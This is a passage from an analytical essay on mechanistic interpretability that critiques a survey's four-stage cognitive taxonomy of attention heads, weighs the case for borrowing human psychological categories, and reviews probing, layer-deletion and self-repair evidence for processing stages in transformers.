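Zheng and colleagues describe the task as follows:

1. *Recall.* Subject heads and relation heads trigger the recall that the answer should be a person's name.
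2. *Identification.* Duplicate token heads detect that "John" is repeated, and name mover heads bring both names to the last position.
3. *Identification and reasoning.* Previous token and induction heads attend to "John" and pass the information to inhibition heads, which lower its score.
4. *Expression.* Amplification heads raise the score of "Mary".

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found contains none of the heads in the first or last step. The subject and relation heads come from *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024), which studied factual prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", mainly in the model Pythia-2.8b. The amplification heads come from *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model about 600 times the size of GPT-2 small.

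The recall step does respond to a real gap. GPT-2 small gave "Mary" an average probability of 49%, so some part of it must favour names over all the other words that could follow "to". The measure that Wang and colleagues used can't detect this part. Suppose a head adds $c$ points to the score of every name. Then

$$(s_{\text{Mary}} + c) - (s_{\text{John}} + c) = s_{\text{Mary}} - s_{\text{John}}$$

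and the lead stays the same. Chughtai and colleagues noticed this omission themselves and argued, from what they had seen in factual recall, that the missing part matters. But they didn't look for it in GPT-2 small. Zheng and colleagues present as a finding what is so far an inference from another task. They aren't consistent about the stage either, since elsewhere in the survey they put subject and relation heads under identification.

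The expression step has less support. Even in Chinchilla, amplification is only a hypothesis. Lieberum and colleagues based it on the heads' late position and their attention to the last few tokens. In GPT-2 small, the name movers already write "Mary" into the output, and the last head with a strong direct effect on the lead, 11.10, reduces it.

Zheng and colleagues also describe the name movers as copying both names before the inhibition heads deal with "John". This can't be the order in GPT-2 small, because the S-inhibition heads are in earlier layers than the name movers. The S-inhibition heads direct the name movers' attention, so "John" gets a lower score mainly because the name movers copy it less. GPT-5's description of the circuit in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) makes the same simplification by having the inhibition heads suppress the score of "John" directly.

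The stages look odd when applied to the circuit in its actual order:

| Class of head | Role in the circuit | Stage in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | Locates the first "John" | Identification |
| Previous token | Helps the induction heads locate it | Identification |
| Induction | Locates the first "John" | Reasoning |
| S-inhibition | Directs attention away from "John" | Reasoning |
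| Name mover | Copies "Mary" into the output | Identification |

The model would go from identification to reasoning and back to identification, then answer without an expression stage. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this return to an earlier stage at a deeper layer is an exception to their usual pattern. But the return results from their decision to classify name movers as identification heads because the information these heads use comes from the sentence. If they had classified the heads by what they do with that information, name movers would be expression heads, and the sequence would be identification, reasoning, expression. That is quite close to the three steps that Wang and colleagues describe, so the scheme could have fitted this circuit better.

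### Other heads that fit badly

In the multiple-choice study, Lieberum and colleagues asked how Chinchilla produces the right letter once it knows which answer is right. They deliberately left out how it retrieves the knowledge. They found 45 components, 32 of them attention heads, that accounted for 80% of the positive direct contributions to the correct letter's score. They then grouped the heads by where they attend:

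- Correct letter heads attend to the letter of the right answer and copy it into the output.
- Uniform heads attend about equally to A, B, C and D.
- Single letter heads attend mostly to one fixed letter.
- Amplification heads attend to the last few tokens.

Zheng and colleagues put the uniform heads, which they call constant heads, and the single letter heads under Knowledge Recalling. In their account, the model starts by spreading its attention over the options or guessing one. But both kinds of head attend to letters printed in the prompt. Most single letter heads also behave the same whichever answer is right, so they can't be supplying knowledge about the question. Lieberum and colleagues selected all these heads for their direct effect on the output, which gives little reason to place them in an opening stage.

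A control experiment makes the recall label harder to defend. Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that required no factual knowledge, such as which of four options matches a given word fragment. Chinchilla used largely the same components for these questions as for real exam questions, although the only heads the researchers name among these components are the correct letter and amplification heads. If the uniform and single letter heads were also among them, they were active on questions that required no factual recall.

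Correct letter heads and name movers do nearly the same job. Both find the right item in the prompt and copy it into the output, yet Zheng and colleagues put the first under reasoning and the second under identification. They also put duplicate token heads and induction heads in different stages, although Wang and colleagues say the two perform the same role in their circuit. The two work differently, and "reasoning" is an understandable label for induction heads on some tasks because they can continue a pattern. But in Wang and colleagues' circuit, an induction head does no more reasoning than a duplicate token head, so the stage that suits it depends on the task.

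The scheme has a similar problem with subject heads, which read a fact about the subject from its activation and write it to the last position. Memory heads do much the same, but only memory heads are classified under recall. Zheng and colleagues also describe mixed heads as collecting the outputs of subject and relation heads, and therefore put them under expression. In the original study, however, mixed heads attend to the subject and the relation directly and work alongside the other two kinds.

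Other types don't correspond to any operation. Truthfulness heads, for example, are classified under reasoning because their activity correlates with true answers. This correlation could arise because the heads help compute the answer, or because they encode a result computed by other components.

The multiple-choice study does support one of the scheme's divisions. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla was right 26% of the time, about the same as guessing, when it had to give a letter, but 32% when the researchers scored the text of each answer instead. For the 70-billion version, the figures were 68% and 65%. The smaller model seems to have had some of the knowledge but not the ability to turn it into a letter, so knowing an answer and giving its letter are probably separate abilities.

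There is also evidence about the order of the stages. Content gatherer heads, which Zheng and colleagues put under identification, bring information about the right answer to the last position. Path patching showed that the correct letter heads use this information to select a letter. The most important content gatherer is in layer 24 of 80, and the correct letter head with the largest direct effect is in layer 40, so in this case identification precedes what Zheng and colleagues call reasoning.

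Even in this example, though, expression may begin before the final stage. Lieberum and colleagues found three heads, in layers 26, 32 and 35, that resembled amplification heads and influenced where the correct letter heads attend. They suspected that these heads strengthen the signal from the content gatherers. If so, amplification can happen before the model has selected an answer, as well as afterwards.

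### Loops and skipped stages

Zheng and colleagues describe the relationship between the stages as "a graph-like transformation", in which people and models can return to an earlier stage. They also suggest that a model may skip expression on simple tasks. This flexible order is closer to ACT-R than a strict sequence is, since an ACT-R model also goes back and forth between its parts. It also fits the evidence better, because neither the indirect object circuit nor the multiple-choice circuit follows the four stages in order.

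The cost is that fewer results could count against the scheme. Imagine a circuit with five groups of heads that act one after another, and suppose a researcher assigns each group to one of the four stages. There are $4^5 = 1{,}024$ possible sequences. How many of them the scheme allows depends on its rules:

| Rule | Sequences allowed |
|---|---|
| All four stages occur, in order | 4 |
| The model may skip stages but never go back | 56 |
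| The model may skip stages and go back | 1,024 |

Under the last rule, no sequence could refute the scheme. Zheng and colleagues also say that most heads follow the usual order. That claim could be false, but testing it would require assigning each head to a stage without considering its layer. They don't give a rule for doing this, and they accept that their stages may overlap.

ACT-R also allows steps to repeat, but it has other constraints. Only one rule fires at a time, declarative memory handles only one request at a time, and each cycle takes roughly a fixed time. A researcher who proposes too many steps for a task will predict that people take longer than they do.

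The four-stage scheme could have constraints too. For example, it could require a recall head to contribute information that is absent from the prompt, and require that contribution to change when researchers edit the stored fact. Single letter heads would then not count as recall heads, because they contribute a letter that the prompt already contains.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that a person who is missing a piece of information may go back to an earlier stage to recall it. A transformer can't go back within a forward pass, so it needs a head in a later layer to perform a similar operation, and training may not have produced one.

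### Why most heads fall into two stages

Zheng and colleagues name roughly 17 types of head under identification and 12 under reasoning, but only four under recall and five under expression. They attribute this imbalance to researchers' choice of topic. Models are good at using the text they are given, so most interpretability researchers have studied that ability.

The choice of tasks supports this explanation. Indirect object identification was still a common test case in 2026, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives practical reasons for using it: the answer is a single token, and researchers can vary the names and places in a template and compare their results with earlier findings. A task like this is likely to reveal heads that find and copy things in the prompt, but it will reveal very little about how a model recalls history or plans the wording of a paragraph.

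The measurements also exclude some components. Wang and colleagues compared only the two names, which hides any head that favours names in general. Lieberum and colleagues compared only the four letters, and they point out that this ignores the part of the model that determines that the answer should be one of those letters. They had found several such components in early experiments. Some of the missing recall and expression heads may therefore have been in models that researchers had already examined.

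The imbalance probably also comes partly from the models themselves. Zheng and colleagues classify only attention heads, and they say elsewhere in the survey that MLP layers store much of a model's knowledge, so a model could recall a great deal with relatively few recall heads. Attention heads move information between positions, so it is not surprising that many of them select things from the prompt.

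The totals depend too much on how the heads are classified to settle the matter. If the constant and single letter heads don't belong under recall, that stage loses half of its types. Moving the name movers and their backups to expression would raise that stage from five types to seven. The totals are also counts of names in the literature, and one name may cover a single head in one model and dozens in another. A better estimate would require testing every head in a model for all four functions, on tasks chosen to involve each of them.

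The survey is still useful as an index. Researchers had reported their findings across many papers, sometimes using different names for the same type of head, such as inhibition and suppression heads. Zheng and colleagues collected these findings and recorded the model families in which each type had appeared. Their record makes it easy to see that researchers have looked for few of the types in more than a handful of models. They also noticed that three separate studies of GPT-2, including one on syllogisms, had found similar arrangements of mover, induction and inhibition heads. That pattern comes from the experiments and doesn't depend on the four-stage scheme.

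## Arguments for and against borrowing human categories

The four-stage scheme fits some circuits badly, but the problem could be that scheme rather than borrowing from psychology. Neuroscientists have long argued about whether to start from mental functions or from neurons. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) applies the lessons of that dispute to neural networks.

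Researchers working top-down start with a capacity, such as recalling facts, break it down into operations, and look for the parts that perform them. Those working bottom-up observe and disturb the parts first, then try to work out which capacity they serve. A cognitive taxonomy is top-down, but a top-down researcher could equally well start with an algorithm from a computer science textbook. Some arguments for human categories are therefore really arguments for having a hypothesis of any kind.

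### The need for a hypothesis

Vilas and colleagues think that researchers can't do without prior assumptions. Applied to human categories, their reasoning becomes:

1. A network has too many parts, and combinations of parts, for anyone to examine them all.
2. Researchers therefore need assumptions about what to look for.
3. Psychology offers assumptions that have already survived tests on people.
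4. So it is reasonable to start with psychology's categories.

The first premise is hard to dispute. GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, but they form more than $10^{28}$ different sets of 26, the number of heads in the indirect object circuit. Some evidence for the second premise comes from neuroscience. Researchers had long known where the brain processes speech, but they understood the regions' functions better only after hypothesising the steps involved. Projects to map the brain's wiring in fine detail, by contrast, have not produced the explanations of cognition that their supporters expected.

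The argument is weakest where it moves from needing hypotheses to needing hypotheses drawn from human psychology. Kevin Wang and colleagues found the indirect object circuit by working backwards from the model's output. They needed a task and a measure of success, but no theory of how people read sentences with indirect objects. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) describes a proposal by McCoy and colleagues to draw hypotheses from the task the model is trained on, which is predicting the next token. This approach suggests checking whether a model does worse on tasks that are rare in its training data, a weakness that tests designed for people could easily miss.

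### Which level a borrowed word describes

Vilas and colleagues organise hypotheses by the levels of explanation that David Marr and Tomaso Poggio proposed in 1976. The best-known version has three levels. Vilas and colleagues use four, and illustrate them with factual recall:

| Level | What it describes | Proposal for factual recall |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What the system does, and why | It completes a fact, given a subject and a relation |
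| Algorithmic | The steps | Raise the scores of attributes linked to the subject and to the relation, combine them, and pick the highest |
| Primitive operations | The basic operations behind the steps | Match a stored pattern and return the information paired with it |
| Implementation | The parts that carry them out | MLP or attention layers |

At the computational level, a fact is a triple $(S, R, A)$ of subject, relation and attribute. The task is to turn an incomplete triple into a complete one that belongs to a given set of facts:

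$$(\text{France}, \text{capital}, \perp) \rightarrow (\text{France}, \text{capital}, \text{Paris})$$

In the algorithm in the table, "France" might raise the scores of Paris, Lyon and the euro, while "capital" raises those of Paris, Rome and Tokyo. Paris ends up with the highest score because both words raise it. Another algorithm might look up "capital of France" as a single item. Both produce "Paris", so correct answers can't distinguish them, but only in the first would "France" also raise the score of Lyon.

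Researchers can know every weight in a network, or find a part that matters, and still not know which algorithm the network uses. Vilas and colleagues suspect that attempts to edit a fact where it seems to be stored sometimes fail because researchers have misidentified what that part does. They propose letting the levels constrain one another. For example, a proposed capacity has to be one that a transformer can compute, and a surprising measurement may force researchers to revise the proposed algorithm.

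The levels also help clarify what someone claims by using a borrowed word. "Recall" can simply describe the task, which implies nothing about human memory. Calling a group of heads a "recall stage" is a claim about the algorithm and its implementation, and success at the task can't establish it. In *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that models and people may solve the same problem with different representations and search strategies.

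### Studying networks without a prior theory

In *Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah defends the bottom-up approach. His example is a vision model that contains a detector for dog heads. Just before that detector, the model has others for snouts, fur and eyes. A probe can combine these to predict a dog head very accurately, so it will report a dog-head detector in a layer that doesn't have one yet. Olah generalises from cases like this:

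1. A network contains a lot of computation that correlates with any plausible hypothesis.
2. A top-down search will therefore often find supporting evidence, even for a hypothesis that is wrong.
3. Claims about a small enough circuit are open to something close to mathematical proof.
4. So researchers should study small pieces "without an a priori theory" and build upwards.

Olah accepts that claims about small circuits cover very little of a model's behaviour. He hopes researchers will eventually find larger structures, comparable to the organs of a body, so he objects only to introducing high-level categories too early.

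Vilas and colleagues quote a related worry from the neuroscientist György Buzsáki. He argues that most terms for behaviour are older than neuroscience, so there is little guarantee that each one matches a distinct mechanism in the brain. There must be even less guarantee that each matches one in a transformer, which the people who coined the terms never had in mind.

Vilas and colleagues reply that bottom-up researchers make assumptions too. These researchers choose which parts to examine, which inputs to vary and which behaviours to record, and a person usually decides what the results mean. They also tend to start with small networks and assume that the approach will work on large ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes early results that illustrate the problem of labels. In the mid-2010s, researchers inspected individual neurons and found some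 that tracked quotation marks, line lengths and negation, all of which readers already have words for. A neuron that tracked something unfamiliar might have looked like noise.

Vilas and colleagues also argue for top-down work on the grounds that all research depends on assumptions, which people can examine only if somebody has stated them. They therefore think it is better to start with an explicit theory than to believe that one has none. They recommend combining top-down and bottom-up work.

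Their reply shows that bottom-up research isn't free of theory, but it doesn't show that the two approaches are equally risky. Many researchers once assumed that the meaningful units of a network were single neurons. They could see the problem with this assumption when many neurons turned out to respond to several unrelated things, and they began to look for directions across many neurons instead. The mistake in Olah's example is harder to notice because the probe scores well.

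Researchers also need to test the assumptions they state. The four stages are explicit, but a scheme that lets a model skip and repeat them allows any sequence. Vilas and colleagues therefore ask for severe tests, which are likely to refute a proposed mechanism if it is absent. To check whether a test is severe, researchers can try it on a system whose design they know. They can also compare the predictions with those for an untrained model, and ask whether another mechanism would produce the same result.

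### Names that claim too much

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers for giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and GOAL, which he called wishful mnemonics. Such a name describes what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does, as Paine (2009) explains in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a review with the same title as McDermott's paper.

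One of McDermott's examples was a program that linked a node called HAPPINESS to another called STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node contained nothing except its name. He suggested replacing key names with arbitrary symbols such as G1073 and seeing whether the program still looked impressive. *Truly Part of You*, on the site Read the Sequences, extends the test to every suggestive name in a program.

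The argument also applies to attention heads. In psychology, "recall" implies more than producing stored information. For instance, recall depends on cues, and people often recognise things they couldn't recall. An experiment on a head usually tests very few of these properties. If the label leads readers to assume the rest, they will believe more than anyone has shown.

The usual defence is that experts treat these words as shorthand and aren't misled. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, answers that the words can still mislead journalists and the public, and can unconsciously affect how experts think about their own systems. She adds that researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test, which makes a good score sound like proof of the skill.

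Ibrahim and Cheng measured how common such language is. They removed the name of a system from each sentence and used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the gap better than "it". In computer science abstracts that mention a system, network or model, the share with at least one sentence of this kind rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For abstracts about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language processing, interpretability was among the three topics with the highest rates. These figures show that the habit is widespread, but not that it leads to false conclusions, since a sentence like "The model retrieves the capital" may sound human and still be accurate.

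Attention heads do better on McDermott's test than his own example did. Renaming "memory heads" to "type G1073" would not affect the evidence that these heads retrieve stored attributes of a subject. It would only remove the suggestion that they resemble human memory, which needs separate evidence.

Avoiding psychological words doesn't solve the whole problem, because a mechanism-first taxonomy can still be full of what the philosopher Carl Craver calls filler terms. Vilas and colleagues mention these terms, such as "encode", "represent" and "produce", which can hide the fact that nobody knows how an activity takes place.

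### Categories that always fill up

Researchers who start with a role and look for parts of a model that fit it will nearly always find some. For example, if they score all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on recall, identification, reasoning and expression, and assign the top scorers to each category, every category will contain some heads. Finding heads for each category is therefore not evidence for the categories.

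Researchers who borrow categories from psychology can guard against false matches by using tests that can leave a category empty. If a recall test passes 5% of heads by chance, it will find about seven "recall heads" in a model that has 144 attention heads and no recall heads. If a second, independent test has the same error rate, an average of $144 \times 0.05^2 = 0.36$ heads would pass both by chance, so several heads passing both would be unlikely to be luck. Those heads might still not be recall heads, because a head whose removal damages every answer would also pass both tests. Researchers therefore also need control tasks that require no recall.

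### Concepts without a human name

A more radical objection is that models may use concepts that no human vocabulary covers:

1. Training favours whatever improves a model's predictions, whether or not people can understand it.
2. It may therefore produce distinctions for which people have no concept.
3. Methods that begin with human labels will mostly miss these.
4. So the familiar concepts that researchers find are not a fair sample of what models contain.

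*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) supports the third premise by going through the methods. Probes need labelled examples, and other techniques need contrasting cases that a researcher has chosen. Even methods that work without labels are usually valued for producing features that people can name.

Pierucci and colleagues write $M$ for the distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ for those in $M$ that people can adequately interpret. The remainder is $X = M \setminus H$. They also argue mathematically that a network's internal states allow more possible distinctions than people could ever describe. Nearly all of those distinctions are arbitrary groupings of states, which makes the result less alarming. They accept that only experiments can show whether trained models use any of them.

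The best evidence for the second premise comes from chess. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) describes how Schut and colleagues extracted concepts that people had lacked from the chess program AlphaZero and successfully taught them to four top grandmasters. However, AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, whereas language models learn mostly from human writing and so are more likely to develop human concepts.

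That reason applies better to topics than to processing steps. Representing Texas helps a model predict text about Texas, but text contains little information about how its writers retrieved what they knew. It is therefore more reasonable to expect a "Texas" feature in a language model than a human sequence of recall and reasoning.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that networks often rely on concepts that aren't obvious to people. But they also conjecture that people can understand the algorithms learned by networks that generalise to new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it.

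Hewitt and colleagues propose inventing words. OpenAI's "sentiment neuron" is a unit whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews fairly well. They would rename it $\text{sentiment}_M$ to remind researchers that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways they haven't discovered. They also trained a new word, $\text{good}_M$, to stand for a model's own standard of a good response, and used it in prompts without changing the model's weights.

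One objection to inventing new terms is that existing words can describe anything, if only at length. Hewitt and colleagues reply that a short word is easier to combine with others, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". The objection still has some force, because human language may already have a word for a concept that psychology lacks. The small transformer that learned modular addition used the Fourier transform, which no theory of mental arithmetic would have suggested but mathematicians had already named. Researchers who find an unfamiliar operation could look for a term in mathematics and computer science before inventing one.

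Researchers can study a representation even if no vocabulary fits it. Pierucci and colleagues distinguish locating a representation from interpreting it. Researchers might reliably find the same activation pattern, change it, and predict the effect on the output while still disagreeing about what it means. A taxonomy could list such a pattern by its location and effects without naming it.

### What human analogies have contributed

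Ibrahim and Cheng criticise anthropomorphic thinking but credit it with several advances. These include training models to follow instructions, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks the model to work through a problem step by step. They also credit it with helping researchers characterise hallucination, sycophancy and deception. They want researchers to keep using human analogies alongside other approaches.

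Another argument for borrowing human categories is that human analogies have led to useful methods before, so they may do so again. This argument is sound but limited, because a method can work for reasons unrelated to the analogy. Ibrahim and Cheng cite evidence that demonstrations made of random tokens can improve performance as much as chain-of-thought does. Other researchers have trained models to reason by passing internal activations forward instead of writing words, and have gotten models to follow instructions without training them on instructions.

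Their objection to the word "hallucination" is more relevant to a taxonomy. A model produces false statements through the same next-token prediction as true ones, and the label obscures this. It may also lead researchers to look for a special fault that doesn't exist. A category such as "truthfulness head" carries the same risk.

The analogies that Ibrahim and Cheng credit mostly concern how people train, prompt and evaluate models. They do not classify internal parts, so their success only indirectly supports a cognitive taxonomy.

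### Whether there is one right taxonomy

All these arguments depend on what makes a taxonomy correct. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability researchers rely on unexamined ideas about explanation, and would make faster progress by working with philosophers, who have long examined these ideas in other sciences.

One example is the belief that a network has a single true decomposition. Researchers often use sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features, only a few of which are active at once. Depending on the settings, the same activations may yield one broad feature or several narrower ones. This looks like a failure to anyone who expects one correct set of features. Williams and colleagues draw a comparison with biology, where cells, organs and whole animals are all legitimate subjects of study.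 They propose judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for a particular purpose.

They also point out that "feature" can mean either something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, or what that thing represents, such as Texas. Philosophers call these the vehicle and the content. The distinction prevents a common mistake in discussions of stages, which is to assume that finding a vehicle for Texas shows which operation produced it.

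On a pluralist view, a cognitive taxonomy and a mechanism-first taxonomy of the same attention heads could both be right. One might help people find relevant research while the other helps them predict what happens when a head is removed. But pluralism can excuse a weak taxonomy, because almost any taxonomy is useful for something. Researchers therefore need to state a taxonomy's purpose before they test it.

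### Signs of bias

Calling a taxonomy biased is not very informative unless someone can check the charge. Four signs are fairly easy to look for:

| Sign | What to check |
|---|---|
| There is no category for "none of these" | Could a component have remained unclassified, and did any? |
| There is no rival taxonomy as a control | Did anyone sort the same components in another way and compare the results? |
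| The labels came before the data | Did the labels determine which tasks and components the researchers examined? |
| Explanations for failures came afterwards | Did the new explanation lead to a prediction, and did anyone test it? |

A taxonomy that shows all four signs may still be right, but the signs indicate that the evidence would have looked much the same if the taxonomy were wrong.

As a control, researchers could sort a model's heads in three ways: into four cognitive categories, four categories based on where the heads attend, and four random groups. For each grouping, they would use the average effect of removing the other heads in a group to predict the effect of removing the remaining one. If the cognitive categories predict no better than the random groups, they carry no information about these effects. If they predict better than the random groups but no better than the attention-based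 categories, the human labels may describe a difference that researchers could have measured without them. Shah and colleagues recommend this sort of comparison for models of human cognition, because a good fit by one candidate model shows only that the model is possible.

Choosing labels before examining the data, as Vilas and colleagues may seem to recommend, is good practice when the labels come with predictions that could fail. But if researchers write one set of questions per label and study only those questions, they are unlikely to find a fifth category or discover that two of the four are the same.

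It is sometimes reasonable to explain a failed prediction afterwards. If removing the supposed reasoning heads leaves a model's reasoning intact, backup heads may have taken over, as they do when the name mover heads in GPT-2 small are removed. Researchers can test this explanation by removing the backups as well, which should do much more damage if the explanation is right.

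## Stages inferred from probing, deleting and swapping layers

Researchers can also look for stages in whole layers by measuring the same property at every depth and noting where it changes. The best-known early attempt took its stages from software engineering rather than psychology.

### The language pipeline in BERT

Programs that analysed text used to work as a pipeline. One program labelled each word's part of speech, the next parsed the grammar, and later ones found names, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and matched pronouns to the things they refer to (coreference). Tenney, Das and Pavlick looked for these steps in BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in missing words, in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019). Unlike in the models described so far, a position in BERT can also receive information from later positions.

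They trained probes on eight tasks of this kind. Each probe received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT. To estimate how much depth a task needs, they trained one probe on the input vectors alone, another on those plus layer 1, and so on up to layer 24. If $\Delta_\ell$ is the improvement in the probe's score from adding layer $\ell$, the task's expected layer is

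$$E = \frac{\sum_{\ell} \ell\,\Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell} \Delta_\ell}$$

For example, if the score rises by 10 points with layer 1, 5 points with layer 2 and 5 points with layer 6, the expected layer is $(10 + 10 + 30)/20 = 2.5$.

Parts of speech came first, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. A second measure, based on the weight a probe gave to each layer when it had access to all of them, produced the same order. But the two measures disagreed about depth. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, while the probes with full access relied mainly on layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues suggest that shallow cues are enough to guess many of the answers early.

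They also found that individual sentences often broke the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes at first labelled "toronto" as a place. They relabelled it as an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the one being smoked. The semantic role had helped to determine the type of name, whereas a pipeline would determine the type first.

### What the dispute showed about probes

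*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found roughly the same average order in a Dutch and a multilingual version of BERT, but with information spread over more layers than the peaks suggested.

A more serious objection concerns the test examples. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the original results but argued that the tasks differ in how much text a prediction involves. A name may be two words long, whereas a verb and its subject may be ten words apart. For several tasks, the expected layer rose when the examples included longer distances. A task can therefore look late because its examples are long. These invented figures show how:

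| Task | Expected layer, short examples | Expected layer, long examples | Share of long examples | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 3 | 6 | 90% | 5.7 |
| Names | 4 | 7 | 10% | 4.3 |

Slobodkin and colleagues found that in BERT, dependencies can come earlier than names at each of two context lengths, yet later when the lengths are combined. By varying the mix of lengths, they could obtain 196 different rankings of seven tasks. There are 5,040 possible rankings, so the probes still rule out about 96% of them, but they do not identify a single pipeline.

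Another problem is that a probe can learn part of a task by itself. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) trained a common type of probe to label parts of speech from the activations of GPT-2 small. It was right 94% of the time. With a copy of the model with random weights, it was still right 48% of the time, although always choosing the most common label would have scored only 13%. They then trained a set of vectors to put in front of the text so that GPT-2 would produce the label itself. This method also scored 94% on the trained model, but only 13% on the random one. When they used it while removing attention heads to see which ones each task needed, the tasks no longer followed the order that the usual probe had found.

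A model may encode information at a layer without using it there. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) tested this by removing a property from one layer of BERT at a time and measuring how much worse the model became at predicting words. Probes could read the part of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer. When no words in the text were hidden, removing it hurt word prediction most at layer 11 of 12, although the usual account of the pipeline puts parts of speech at the beginning.

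Properties may become decodable in a different order from the one in which a model computes or uses them. For example, BERT could identify parts of speech in its early layers but not use them until later ones.

### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, intervened on whole layers rather than single properties. Their June 2025 revision covers 16 models from five families: GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Most measurements use a million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of varied text.

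In the four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, the researchers deleted each layer in turn by setting its output to zero, so that the residual stream passed through unchanged. They also swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, for example running layers 1-2-3-4-5 in the order 1-2-4-3-5. They did not train the models further to help them adapt.

They compared the results with the normal model in two ways. One was how often the most likely next token stayed the same. The other was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the whole set of probabilities:

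$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_{t} p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

Here $p(t)$ and $q(t)$ are the two probabilities of token $t$. The divergence is zero if the probabilities all match and grows as they differ more.

After a layer was deleted or swapped, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original top-prediction accuracy. That range can't include the first layer, because both interventions were catastrophic there in every model. They made the predictions extremely uncertain rather than concentrating them on one wrong token. In some models, swapping the last two layers did similar damage, though the GPT-2 models' predictions mostly stayed the same. Both interventions did little damage in the middle layers, where swapping was less harmful than deleting.

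A little algebra suggests why. Let $f(x)$ and $g(x)$ be what two neighbouring layers add to the residual stream $x$:

$$\text{normal: } x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$

$$\text{swapped: } x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))$$

$$\text{first layer deleted: } x + g(x)$$

If neither layer depends much on what the other adds, the first two lines both come to about $x + f(x) + g(x)$. The third line still lacks $f(x)$. A swap can therefore be harmless even when both layers do useful work, as long as they do it independently. Lad and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that some operations are commutative, meaning their order doesn't matter, but they want more experiments.

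This counts against a strict sequence in which each middle layer passes a finished result to the next. In an induction circuit, for instance, the second head can't work without the first, so reversing their order would break the circuit. Larger stages could still run in a fixed order. If layers 10 to 20 build up meanings and layers 21 to 30 turn them into predictions, swapping layers 14 and 15 would leave that order intact. Testing for such an order would require moving whole blocks of layers.

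### Self-repair

Self-repair complicates all these deletions, because later components may make up for part of the damage. Suppose a component adds 2 points to the correct token's lead, and later components add 1.5 points more than usual once it is gone. The lead falls by just half a point:

$$\text{measured loss} = \text{direct contribution} - \text{compensation}$$

Repair doesn't require dedicated heads like the backup name movers in GPT-2 small. A head that lowers the leading token's score will lower it less after the lead has shrunk. The normalisation step before the unembedding can also compensate. It scales the final vector to a standard size, so removing one contribution can increase the effect of the others.

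If deleting a layer barely hurts performance, the layer may do very little, other layers may routinely do the same job, or later layers may have compensated for the deletion. To measure this compensation, called self-repair, researchers can hold the later components at their outputs from the intact model and repeat the deletion. If performance now drops much more, self-repair was hiding some of the layer's contribution.

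Self-repair also makes it harder to compare layers at different depths. If researchers delete layer 10 of a 48-layer model, the 38 layers after it could compensate, but no layers come after layer 48. The final layers might therefore look more important than the middle ones even if every layer contributed equally. This doesn't explain why the first layer is indispensable, since it has the most layers after it.

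### Four stages by depth

Lad and colleagues proposed four stages based on the deletion and swapping results and other measurements. They first compared the layers' outputs using centred kernel alignment, which scores how similarly two layers arrange the same set of inputs. The layers formed blocks, and layers were more similar within a block than between blocks. Neighbouring layers are bound to be somewhat similar because each one only adds to the same residual stream, so where the blocks begin and end is more informative than the fact that they exist.

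**Detokenization**, the first stage, joins tokens that belong together, such as the fragments of a long word or a first name and surname. Early attention heads attended mostly to nearby tokens, and attention became less local with depth. Lad and colleagues also compared sequences ending in a four-token word, such as "refurbishments", with sequences that didn't. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 attended strongly from the word's last fragment to its first, but showed no such pattern in the other sequences.

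The damage from deleting the first layer is weaker evidence for this stage. The paper says the first layer works like an extension of the step that turns tokens into vectors, and depends only on the current token. If so, it can't be joining tokens together, and deleting it would ruin the model for another reason.

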